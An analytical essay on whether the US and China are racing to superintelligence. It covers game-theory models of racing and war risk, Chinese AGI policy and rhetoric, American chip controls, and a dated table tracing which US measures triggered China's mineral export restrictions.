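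Katzke and Futerman rate racing alone at only 2 because the winner would still have to survive all three dangers. Many leaders would not accept that number. Someone who believes engineers can control superintelligence, China will not dare to attack, and an American victory would protect free government everywhere may well prefer winning to mutual restraint. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead suggests he would at least consider falling behind a very bad outcome. Katzke and Futerman avoid the problem by assuming that states want security rather than supremacy. If a government wants supremacy, better inspection cannot by itself save an agreement, because that government would cheat even if it were certain its rival was complying.

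Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers means much, and the same caution applies to the thresholds above. But the choice between the two games matters for race framing, which changes little in a prisoner's dilemma because both sides race anyway. In a trust dilemma, each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When an American president says that whoever wins AI wins, Chinese officials have less reason to expect American restraint, and so less reason to hold back themselves.

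### Adding the risk of war

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing looks sensible. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage, which American leaders consider equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would therefore build, because building carries half the risk of disaster that waiting does.

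The example leaves out war. Suppose that building also carries some risk of a war as bad as the other disasters, and that the United States faces the 10 per cent risk of losing control only if it avoids war. The total risk from building is then 10 per cent plus nine-tenths of the risk of war, and it exceeds 20 per cent if the risk of war is above about 11 per cent. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war was between one in three and even. That was one man's guess about a single crisis that ended peacefully, but 11 per cent is not an absurdly high risk of war for a confrontation in which one side fears permanent defeat.

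The answer also depends on how likely China is to build. If American leaders put that likelihood at 50 per cent, building is the less risky choice until the risk of war reaches about 44 per cent. If an agreement with inspections reduced the likelihood of China building to 5 per cent, waiting would be better even with no risk of war. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about China's intentions and whether American behaviour can change them.

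### Whether there is a finish line

A race needs a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say there is no race for economic output, because a country that falls behind this year can catch up later. They think only a decisive advantage could be the finish line of an AI race. If no lead in AI is decisive, the winner-take-all argument fails.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in the American and Chinese industries, argues that no lead in AI is decisive. He says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its chip controls. Leads among individual companies are even shorter. In 2025 the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month. Chinese companies also sell models close to the American ones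 at about a tenth of the price. Graylin concludes that advantage will go to the country that makes the best use of AI throughout its economy, even if another country builds the best model.

His conclusion is a version of the diffusion view, which the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe apply to military power. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that strengthens a country as it spreads through factories, offices and armed forces over many years. A country can adopt such a technology without inventing it. Katzke and Futerman cite this work and accept that if AI develops in this way, the leader will probably never get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage.

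Graylin's best evidence for the diffusion view comes from the American military. He says accrediting a model for national security work can take over 12 months, and he cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude for recent operations against Iran. If the armed forces need a year to start using a model, a three-month lead in the laboratory gives them very little advantage. But these delays result from policy, and a government that believed it was about to win or lose permanently would be tempted to skip the tests, one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe.

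He is less convincing about Claude Mythos Preview. He plays down its importance because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone can use, soon performed about as well in cybersecurity. But OpenAI is also American, so this shows only that Anthropic's lead over an American competitor was short. His point about secrecy is stronger, because unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to Mythos, and software is much harder to guard than the fissile material in a bomb.

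The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). He argues that states could protect their submarines, mobile launchers and missiles with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's scenario fails at its weakest step. But Rendall and his colleagues add that unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis. A war might therefore start because enough people believed in a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage were possible.

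Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, goes further and puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He defines AGI as one system that exceeds people in all cognitive abilities, and thinks machines cannot supply the goals and values that military judgement requires. He worries more about ordinary mistakes, such as leaders starting a war because they overrate their AI, or a financial crisis after investors lose faith in the industry. But a system would not need human values to find a submarine or break into a command network, so his argument about judgement does not rule out a large military advantage.

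### Whether China is running

Even if a decisive advantage is possible, there might be no race for it. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the story of a US–China race for global dominance as largely "a fiction". A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. The companies racing to build AGI are mostly American and are racing each other. Rendall and his colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

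Critics point out that many who promote the race story gain from it. Transformer reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts Senator Ted Cruz's argument in 2025 that America would beat China by innovating faster and should not burden developers with European-style rules. According to *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic began talking about "beating China", apparently to please the incoming Trump administration.

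These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false. The 2017 story does more damage to the claims, because it suggests that Americans were describing a Chinese crash programme without good evidence that one existed.

If China is not racing, the United States has more time than people who see a race believe. But China may be holding back partly because of the chip controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it makes little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on ever larger models when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Supporters of the controls could reasonably call this a success. But if the controls explain some of China's present restraint, that restraint is poor evidence of what China would do with millions of Nvidia chips.

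### How the belief could make itself true

A false belief that a race is under way could start one through a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another less safe and provoke it to respond. If American officials say they must reach superintelligence first to be safe, Chinese officials may conclude that the United States is seeking dominance and expand their own programme. American officials may then cite that expansion as proof that China was racing all along.

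Well before the current boom, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of actually having one. They warned that safety could get less care and that conflict could become more likely. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued that us-versus-them language wins government support for American developers but also gives China an incentive to join an arms race. Transformer reports that ÓhÉigeartaigh now calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

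Some evidence suggests that how Americans talk about AI affects debates in China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out in July 2025, and a Chinese participant said it made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes a plausible way that American race rhetoric could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution.

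It is harder to show that race talk has changed what China builds. Chinese leaders can also see American data centres, military contracts and export rules, and might respond to these in the same way even if American politicians never mentioned a race. Aschenbrenner expects China to mobilise because of what American AI can do. Separating the two causes would require a case in which American language changed while policy and capabilities stayed much the same. The October 2022 chip controls do not meet that test because they restricted Chinese companies directly.

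Surveys could test a smaller part of the argument, the effect of race framing on American opinion. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed people on how likely an AI arms race was to lead to direct military conflict between the United States and China within the next decade or two. Their answers measure how worried they are. To find out whether race language makes people support riskier policies, researchers would have to describe the same policy to two randomly chosen groups, using the word "race" with only one of them.

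Graylin thinks the process can also run in reverse. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he rejects the claim that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Like Katzke and Futerman, he compares the situation to a stag hunt, but his "stag", the large prize that needs cooperation, is superintelligence rather than mutual restraint. He says the United States is now pursuing superintelligence alone while China collects smaller, more reliable gains from ordinary AI. He wants both countries to concentrate on those gains first and pursue superintelligence together later.

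His version fits the winner-take-all argument badly, because the two countries would not cooperate to win a prize that lets one dominate the other. He also admits that military competition is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can sustain cooperation by punishing the other for cheating. But the threat of later punishment has little force if one side thinks it can win outright in the current round, as believers in a decisive advantage do.

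### What faster AI research would change

The best reply to Graylin is that a race to superintelligence does not need a fixed finish line. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. Supremacy would depend on the gap in capabilities, which could grow quickly once one side automated AI research, as Aschenbrenner also argues. Past leads of a few months would then be a poor guide to how long the new lead would last.

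This possibility is less speculative than when Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024. Rendall and his colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the crucial role that AI coding agents now play in AI engineering, and Amodei said in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Rendall and his colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

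None of this yet shows that a small lead grows into a decisive one. Coding agents help every laboratory that can use them, including Chinese ones, so they could speed up the whole field without widening the gap. Ideas also have to go through procurement and production before they become weapons, as Fearon and others point out, so a state that is years ahead in design might still have to build the factories.

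If AI research does accelerate enough to produce a decisive advantage, Graylin's argument from short leads fails and the warnings in *The Manhattan Trap* become more serious. Researchers would have less time to keep each new system under control, and China would have less time to decide whether to attack. Both governments would also be guessing at the size of the gap, because satellites can count missile silos but not measure how capable a model is, and existing tests are imprecise. Rendall and his colleagues warn that each side could enter a war believing it had a good chance of winning.

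## How Beijing sees the contest

In public, Chinese officials say AI should not be a contest between great powers, and they describe American chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. Most Chinese AI policy is about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, some state-backed laboratories have the same aim, and the national plan of March 2026 calls for exploring ways to reach it. Specialists on Chinese policy disagree about how much these ambitions matter.

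### The complaint about chip controls

Beijing's objection has hardly changed in three years. When BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and of "unilateral bullying", according to South China Morning Post's *New US curbs on chip exports to China*. The ministry used the same phrase in May 2025 about American guidance that it considered a worldwide ban on advanced Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend (Xinhua, 2025). After the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun again accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese high-tech industry. NDTV Profit quotes him as promising "necessary steps" in reply.

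The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) also accuses the United States of breaking World Trade Organization rules and regulating companies far outside its territory. It made these charges in 2025 when it announced an investigation into whether American analog chips were being dumped, or sold too cheaply, in China. Analog chips process signals such as sound and temperature and do not train AI models. The ministry nevertheless opened the case with a complaint about AI, which mixed an ordinary trade dispute with the argument over chip controls. Its statements are therefore a poor guide to which American policy provoked which Chinese response.

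The charge of containment has some support. Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" goes well beyond keeping particular weapons out of Chinese hands. Shen Dingli, an international relations scholar in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that Washington's overall goal was to stop China from catching up in core areas. But Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said the rules left the vast majority of semiconductors unrestricted. MOFCOM makes nearly the same complaint about other American blacklists, including one of September 2025 that covered biotechnology, aerospace and logistics companies, so its protests are weak evidence of how much importance the leadership attaches to AI.

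Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and that AI development should not be a "solo performance by a single country" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). In November, two days after the new American rule, he complained of rampant protectionism and called for stable supply chains (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026).

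Beijing presents its own export restrictions as lawful and defensive and, like Washington, cites national security. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the mineral controls protect national security and help prevent wider instability. A clause in China's 2024 order that bans sales of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users remains in force during the truce. Its rationale closely resembles the American one for restricting chips. The wider ban on sales to the United States, which also covered civilian buyers, is harder to defend as a security measure because Beijing has suspended it for the sake of trade relations. The American argument has a similar weakness, since Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

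### Policy for using AI

China's main AI programme is AI Plus, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in August 2025. Its goal is for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027, 90 per cent by 2030 and full coverage by 2035. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German research institute MERICS, Arcesati treats these targets as signals to party officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) compares the programme to Internet Plus, a 2015 plan to spread the internet through the economy. He observes that countries competed over who could make the most of the internet, and that nobody "won" it.

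Spending also suggests that China is not making an all-out attempt to reach AGI first. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Bank of America projected total Chinese AI capital spending of 600–700 billion yuan, or less than $100 billion, in 2025, as Meta-Guide reports. The years differ, and estimates of Chinese public spending are unreliable, but a government that expected to win or lose permanently within a few years would probably spend far more. But the shortage of chips and capital that Kwan Yee Ng described explains part of the gap.

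The government is more concerned about where its chips come from. Arcesati calls self-reliance Beijing's top goal and cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for chip companies. Officials also encourage data centres to switch from American to Chinese chips. Beijing is competing with determination, but these policies would make sense for a country that expected AI to matter for decades.

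The People's Liberation Army wants to build AI into its operations and strategy, a programme it calls "intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), describes the programme's most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding American military capabilities by mid-century. That goal supports the ordinary military case for chip controls, but it doesn't suggest that Chinese commanders expect AI to settle the balance of power around 2030.

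### Evidence of larger ambitions

Chinese company heads talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Chan quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as saying in 2024, "Our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he saw reaching AGI as a moonshot. In 2025 Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and predicted that AI would go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself.

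Some of the talk about AGI in China is marketing, but probably not all of it. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian notes that the head of the AI company Z.ai described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. But she also finds similar ideas among university researchers and scientists close to the state.

It is harder to tell whether the government shares the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that it does. The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a dedicated AGI institute in 2020. The city's 2023 plan included work on new routes to AGI, and Shanghai announced its own AGI programme in April 2025. That month, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to "seize the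 decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

Much of the impression that Xi was describing a race comes from the translation. The Jamestown article also translates the same Chinese words as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which could describe any industry. The article also treats AI Plus as proof that AGI has become a national benchmark, but Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at Davos that the AI Plus document does not mention AGI. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, he added that this did not mean the government failed to understand AGI's importance.

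Even where the term appears, its meaning is uncertain, because the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", as opposed to a system built for one task. After a Politburo meeting used the phrase in 2023, the party newspaper People's Daily explained it by contrasting it with specialised AI. Chan takes this as evidence that officials meant general-purpose AI. But the newspaper also called the technology "strong AI" and said that it could generalise as people do, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI.

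The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is better evidence of official interest. It calls for China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and lists general-purpose large models separately. Qian argues that "Artificial General Intelligence" can therefore no longer mean just general-purpose AI. Chan had written his essay a month earlier, but he still told Congress in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026). The two views are compatible, since the plan's summary leaves AGI out and "explore" is a mild instruction in a document full of concrete demands for industry.

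*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly concludes that AGI is a growing priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley. This fits the evidence better than claims that China has no interest in AGI or that it has a national crash programme.

### A different route and no finish line

Many Chinese researchers also envision a different kind of AI. American laboratories are counting on AI that automates AI research, but several prominent Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence requires "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles or other machines and learns from acting in the physical world. A robot would improve itself by predicting what will happen, acting, observing the result and updating its model. This loop is much slower than one that runs entirely in software.

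*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a nationwide move towards embodied AI and presents it as a serious route to AGI. A CSET article quoted by Daily Planet says that China has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI while spreading ordinary AI through society. Carnegie Endowment's *Embodied AI* (2025) is more cautious, saying that leadership in robotics could in theory put China ahead in the race to AGI but that economic growth and an ageing population are pressing reasons for the investment. MERICS likewise lists AGI only as a possible benefit. A new robot factory is therefore weak evidence of AGI ambitions, because China would have good reasons to build it anyway.

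Qian warns against concluding that Chinese companies have ignored the American route. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that fed records of its own work back into training and discovered over 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Neither described its work as recursive self-improvement, the usual American term for AI that builds better AI. Both had practical reasons to automate programming whether or not they believed in AGI.

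Chan finds little sign in China of the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an insurmountable lead, which is the biggest difference from the American debate. At an AGI conference in Beijing in early 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works, as they did with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, compared AI to the internet, which began in America before Chinese companies took the lead in consumer applications.

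These are the views of scientists and executives, and China's leaders may privately be more worried. But if they share these views, Katzke and Futerman's argument applies poorly to China, because Chinese leaders could understand the case for racing and still expect to catch up.

### What public evidence can show

Chinese plans are written for the people who carry them out, and those people can use the wording for their own purposes. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that present AGI research as part of AI Plus because the programme has official support. Counting mentions of AGI therefore misses some relevant work. It can also exaggerate official interest, since local governments use the term for ordinary AI projects. In 2023, for example, Inner Mongolia held a "general artificial intelligence" applications competition, which drew over 120 companies.

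Xi's views on AI are also hard to infer from his speeches. Before July 2026, he made his most detailed remarks on AI in Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries, as Arcesati explains in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. He addressed his Shanghai speech partly to developing countries that China wants as partners. The speech also contained his first known AI-specific warning about loss of control, but Arcesati doubts that this proves he shares Western researchers' fears. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

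A secret programme would not appear in public plans, so Chan looks at what China does. If Beijing were sprinting towards AGI, he would expect it to import as many H200 chips as possible, take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba, and stop those companies from publishing their best models. As of February 2026, it was doing none of this. Brookings reports that Beijing limited H200 imports to protect its own chip industry, even after Washington allowed the sales. The limits are strong evidence against a sprint because they deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power they badly need.

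Turning down American chips and publishing AI models openly are weaker evidence about China's aims over ten or twenty years. A government that expected a long contest might well turn down American chips now to avoid depending on them later. Chinese companies could also publish their models while they are behind and stop once they lead. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, argues that open models help China too, because developers around the world adopt and improve them, which attracts more users. By July 2026, media outlets had reported that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some models. Chan would count that as a warning sign, though it could equally reflect worries about safety or about foreigners copying Chinese technology.

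### Chinese readings of American race talk

Officials in Beijing have answered race language mostly with counter-messaging. In June 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to Western reporting on US–China rivalry by saying that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", and promoted China's AI conference and governance proposals. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) also quotes the economist Liu Gang as saying that Chinese and American companies still cooperate in robotics, research and open-source software. At the APEC summit in November, Trump called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence" and rejected any global regulation of it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Such remarks help Xi present China to other countries as the more cooperative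 power.

Some Chinese strategists think America is wrong to pursue superintelligence. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts this "messianic" pursuit with Chinese pragmatism. He expects other countries' markets to become the decisive battleground and urges China to win them with cheap, open models. Di thus treats American talk of a race as a reason to compete elsewhere. Chinese defence experts have been more anxious. CSET found that many rated American AI above China's and feared that military AI in either country could cause unintended escalation.

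Beijing's behaviour suggests that it cares more about American rules than American wording. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the American account of the talks used the term "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American choice of words and wanted more discussion, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Two months later, Beijing threatened countermeasures over the rule on rented computing power. The comparison is imperfect, because "super intelligence" is not in itself hostile and Beijing had just held a friendly summit. Reassuring language also seems to have had little effect. In 2023 the Biden administration said it wanted to "de-risk" the relationship with China, not "decouple" from it. Pang Zhongying, a Chinese professor of international affairs, told the South China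 Morning Post that he saw little sign of either country changing course.

US chip controls have affected how China develops AI, but they did not create its ambition to lead the field. Brookings names the controls as one reason Chinese developers concentrate on efficient models, and Fortune (2026) reports that American-led restrictions spurred China to build its own technology. In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming a global AI leader by 2030, according to the United States Studies Centre, and in 2018 Xi called AI a strategic lever in global technological competition. Both came before the chip controls and the release of ChatGPT. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) recounts that American technologists and policymakers began describing a race with China to AGI after that release.

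The remark that Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai suggests that American race language weakened advocates of caution, but there is no comparable evidence that it changed a Chinese budget or plan. The best candidate is the AGI passage in the Five-Year Plan, which appeared eight months after the Trump administration published "Winning the Race", but Qian gives a domestic explanation for it. The passage closely follows ideas that Chinese scientists had promoted since 2024, and one of those scientists, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025, three months before the American plan came out. DeepSeek's success early that year had also made AGI look more attainable.

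Chip controls may have influenced what kind of AGI Chinese researchers want to build. Qian suggests that a shortage of computing power makes theories based on robots and factories more attractive, because they depend less on computing power and more on manufacturing, where China is strong. She thinks the shortage, the government's priorities and sincere scientific belief all contributed. If those researchers are right about embodied AI, the controls will have pushed China towards a route where it has an advantage over the United States.

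## What triggered China's mineral restrictions

China's mineral restrictions count against American chip controls only if the controls caused them. The evidence that they did is strong for the December 2024 export ban, which Beijing announced one day after Washington tightened the controls. Beijing introduced the April 2025 rare-earth licensing in response to tariffs. The evidence for the other restrictions is more mixed. After a major new chip rule in November 2026, Beijing made threats but has so far imposed no new limits on minerals.

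The table covers the seven main restrictions. The licence requirements apply to exports to every country, while the December 2024 ban applied only to the United States. The last column is a judgement based on how quickly China acted, whom it targeted and what the two governments later traded away.

| Announced | US act before it | Chinese act | China's stated reason | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
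| 3 July 2023 | Chip controls of October 2022; Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, which Washington had sought, on 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | National security | Moderate, to chip controls |
| 20 October 2023 | Tighter chip controls, 17 October | Licences for more kinds of graphite | National security | Moderate, to chip controls |
| 15 August 2024 | None close in time | Licences for antimony and superhard materials | National security, non-proliferation | Weak |
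| 3 December 2024 | New chip controls, 2 December | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, and on dual-use goods to its military | National security, non-proliferation | Strong, to chip controls |
| 4 February 2025 | 10% tariff, effective the same day | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | National security, non-proliferation | Strong, to tariffs |
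| 4 April 2025 | "Reciprocal" tariffs, 2 April | Licences for seven rare earths | National security, non-proliferation | Strong, to tariffs |
| 9 October 2025 | Blacklists extended to subsidiaries, 29 September | Licences for five more rare earths, related equipment and technology, and some foreign-made goods | National security; foreigners passing rare earths to military users | Fairly strong, to the blacklist rule; indirect, to chip controls |

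China's stated reasons hardly vary, so they do little to identify a trigger. China did not mention any American measure in its notices of December 2024 and October 2025, although each notice closely followed one. The omission is weak evidence that China was not retaliating, because a government can defend a security measure more easily than open retaliation under World Trade Organization rules.

### Chip controls and the first restrictions

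China announced licensing for gallium and germanium three days after the Netherlands, lobbied by the US, published its own limits on chipmaking machines. That timing suggests a reprisal more strongly than the nine-month gap since the first US chip controls does. Both metals are semiconductor materials, so China's restrictions affected the same industry as Washington's. But they covered buyers in every country, including many that had no part in the chip controls.

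China's graphite rules may have been a response to the European Union as much as to the United States. They came three days after BIS brought Nvidia's H800 under its controls, and that timing looks like retaliation. But graphite is mainly a battery material, and the rules revised temporary controls that China already had. The EU had also opened an investigation into subsidies for Chinese electric cars on 4 October 2023.

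No comparable American measure came shortly before the antimony rules of August 2024. IEA's *Export Controls on Antimony and Other Items* (2025) lists antimony ores, metal and compounds, along with presses and technology for making synthetic diamond, a "superhard" material used for cutting and grinding. Thomson Reuters' *China implements new export controls on antimony and superhard materials* (2024) gives the official aims as national security and non-proliferation. CISTEC (2024), a Japanese centre for export-control compliance, found that some of the controlled items match those in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on military and dual-use exports, while others go beyond it. The partial match is some evidence that the official aims were sincere, because China does not belong to the arrangement and would have had little reason to follow its list if it only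 wanted to hurt American chipmakers.

China's December 2024 mineral ban is the clearest case of retaliation. On 2 December the Biden administration blocked sales to China of 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three software programs, and blacklisted 140 Chinese companies, according to The Decoder's *US cuts off China's access to chip manufacturing equipment*. Raimondo called these the "strongest controls ever enacted" to weaken China's ability to make the advanced chips its armed forces use.

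China replied the next day with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). Its first clause prohibits exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. The second in principle bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and requires stricter checks on buyers of graphite. The notice also makes anyone, in any country, legally liable for passing the Chinese goods on to an American buyer.

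Trump, then president-elect, had threatened a new tariff on Chinese goods the week before, but Beijing took no action on minerals until the chip rule appeared. It already had the legal authority to act, because new regulations on dual-use exports had taken effect on 1 December. Thomson Reuters' *China* (2024) describes the ban both as a step that followed those regulations and as the latest round of a trade conflict. The regulations explain how China could act so quickly, but not why it singled out the United States on 3 December.

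### Tariffs and the rare earths

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods took effect on 4 February. The same day, China announced tariffs on American coal, gas and other products, and export licence requirements for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. Some of these metals are used in electronics, but the fact that China announced the requirements alongside tariffs ties them to the trade war.

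China restricted mineral exports again in April 2025. Two days after Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world, it began requiring export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The American broadcaster VOA describes the decision as part of the tension that followed the tariff announcement. Washington had blacklisted several dozen Chinese technology companies in late March, but its next major chip restriction, a licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, came after the Chinese move. Tariffs, rather than chip controls, were therefore the American policy behind the magnet shortages of 2025.

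The chip dispute may still have contributed indirectly. By April 2025, Chinese officials had been licensing mineral exports for nearly two years and had already banned some in response to a chip rule. But they could have learned to license rare earths without that experience, since the tariffs gave them a strong reason to restrict exports and China's near-monopoly on refining gave them the means.

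According to the law firm Pillsbury, exporters do not need a licence under the April rules for electronic components and products made by further processing magnet materials. A Chinese factory can therefore export some finished goods without a licence, even when it would need one to export the magnets inside them.

### The October 2025 rules

On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The Commerce Department said this closed a "significant loophole" that let blacklisted companies evade the restrictions by creating new firms abroad. Liu reported in *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* that the change could affect tens of thousands of companies. MOFCOM promised "necessary measures" in reply. The rule was only partly a chip control, because it affected makers of drones and other technology as well as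 Chinese chip companies.

China published six notices ten days later. 贾, 蒋 and colleagues (2025) concluded in *中国出口管制新规要点解析*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that the notices responded to recent American measures and also completed a control system that China was already building for strategic resources. Good evidence supports both conclusions.

One of the six, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), says that China will in principle refuse exports to subsidiaries in which a listed company holds 50 per cent or more, the same ownership test as in the new American rule. But the notice also includes detailed lists of goods, a model declaration for each company in a supply chain and a licensing procedure for foreign applicants. Officials are unlikely to have devised all this in ten days. The American rule therefore probably affected when China published the notices,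 and perhaps how severe they were, more than whether China drafted them. New American port fees on Chinese ships, due on 14 October, gave Beijing another reason to act that week.

The ministry gave a different explanation. According to Mondaq, it said some foreigners had been passing on Chinese rare earths, directly or after processing, for military and other sensitive uses. In a question-and-answer session that SMM published in English as *Ministry of Commerce*, it also called such controls a common international practice. Neither claim rules out retaliation, because a government can address a real problem at a time that suits it.

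**How the 0.1 per cent test worked.** Notice 61 applied to magnets containing certain rare earths, to parts and modules with those magnets inside, and to sputtering targets, the metal blocks chip factories use to deposit very thin layers. A foreign company would have needed MOFCOM's permission to send such an item from one foreign country to another if the listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. For example, a German firm selling a €1,000 motor to a customer in Mexico would have needed a Chinese licence if the motor contained €1 worth of Chinese dysprosium. Although the test covered only these items, motors and similar parts are common enough for the effect to be very wide.

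A second test covered goods that foreign factories made with specified Chinese technologies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compared both tests to American export rules but noted that China's covered many commercial goods whether or not they had a security use. The 0.1 per cent threshold was not unusually strict by American standards, because the American controls of December 2024 had cut the threshold for American content in some chipmaking equipment from 25 per cent to zero.

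**Advanced chips and military AI.** Under a separate clause in Notice 61, MOFCOM would judge some export applications case by case. These cover goods for developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller (the figure is a label for how advanced the manufacturing process is), memory chips with 256 or more layers, and the equipment and materials needed for either. They also cover goods for research on AI "with potential military uses". Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, likened the clause to American restrictions on Chinese chipmaking.

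The clause shows that China had the chip dispute in mind, but it was milder than the rest of the notice. China would in principle refuse exports to foreign armed forces and for uses that could improve military capabilities, but it would review exports to chip factories case by case and might approve them. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, questioned how this would differ from an ordinary licence review. The clause may have mainly warned chipmakers that Beijing could stop their supplies. According to Geopolitechs, an unnamed source said that ASML was lobbying Dutch and American officials for alternatives.

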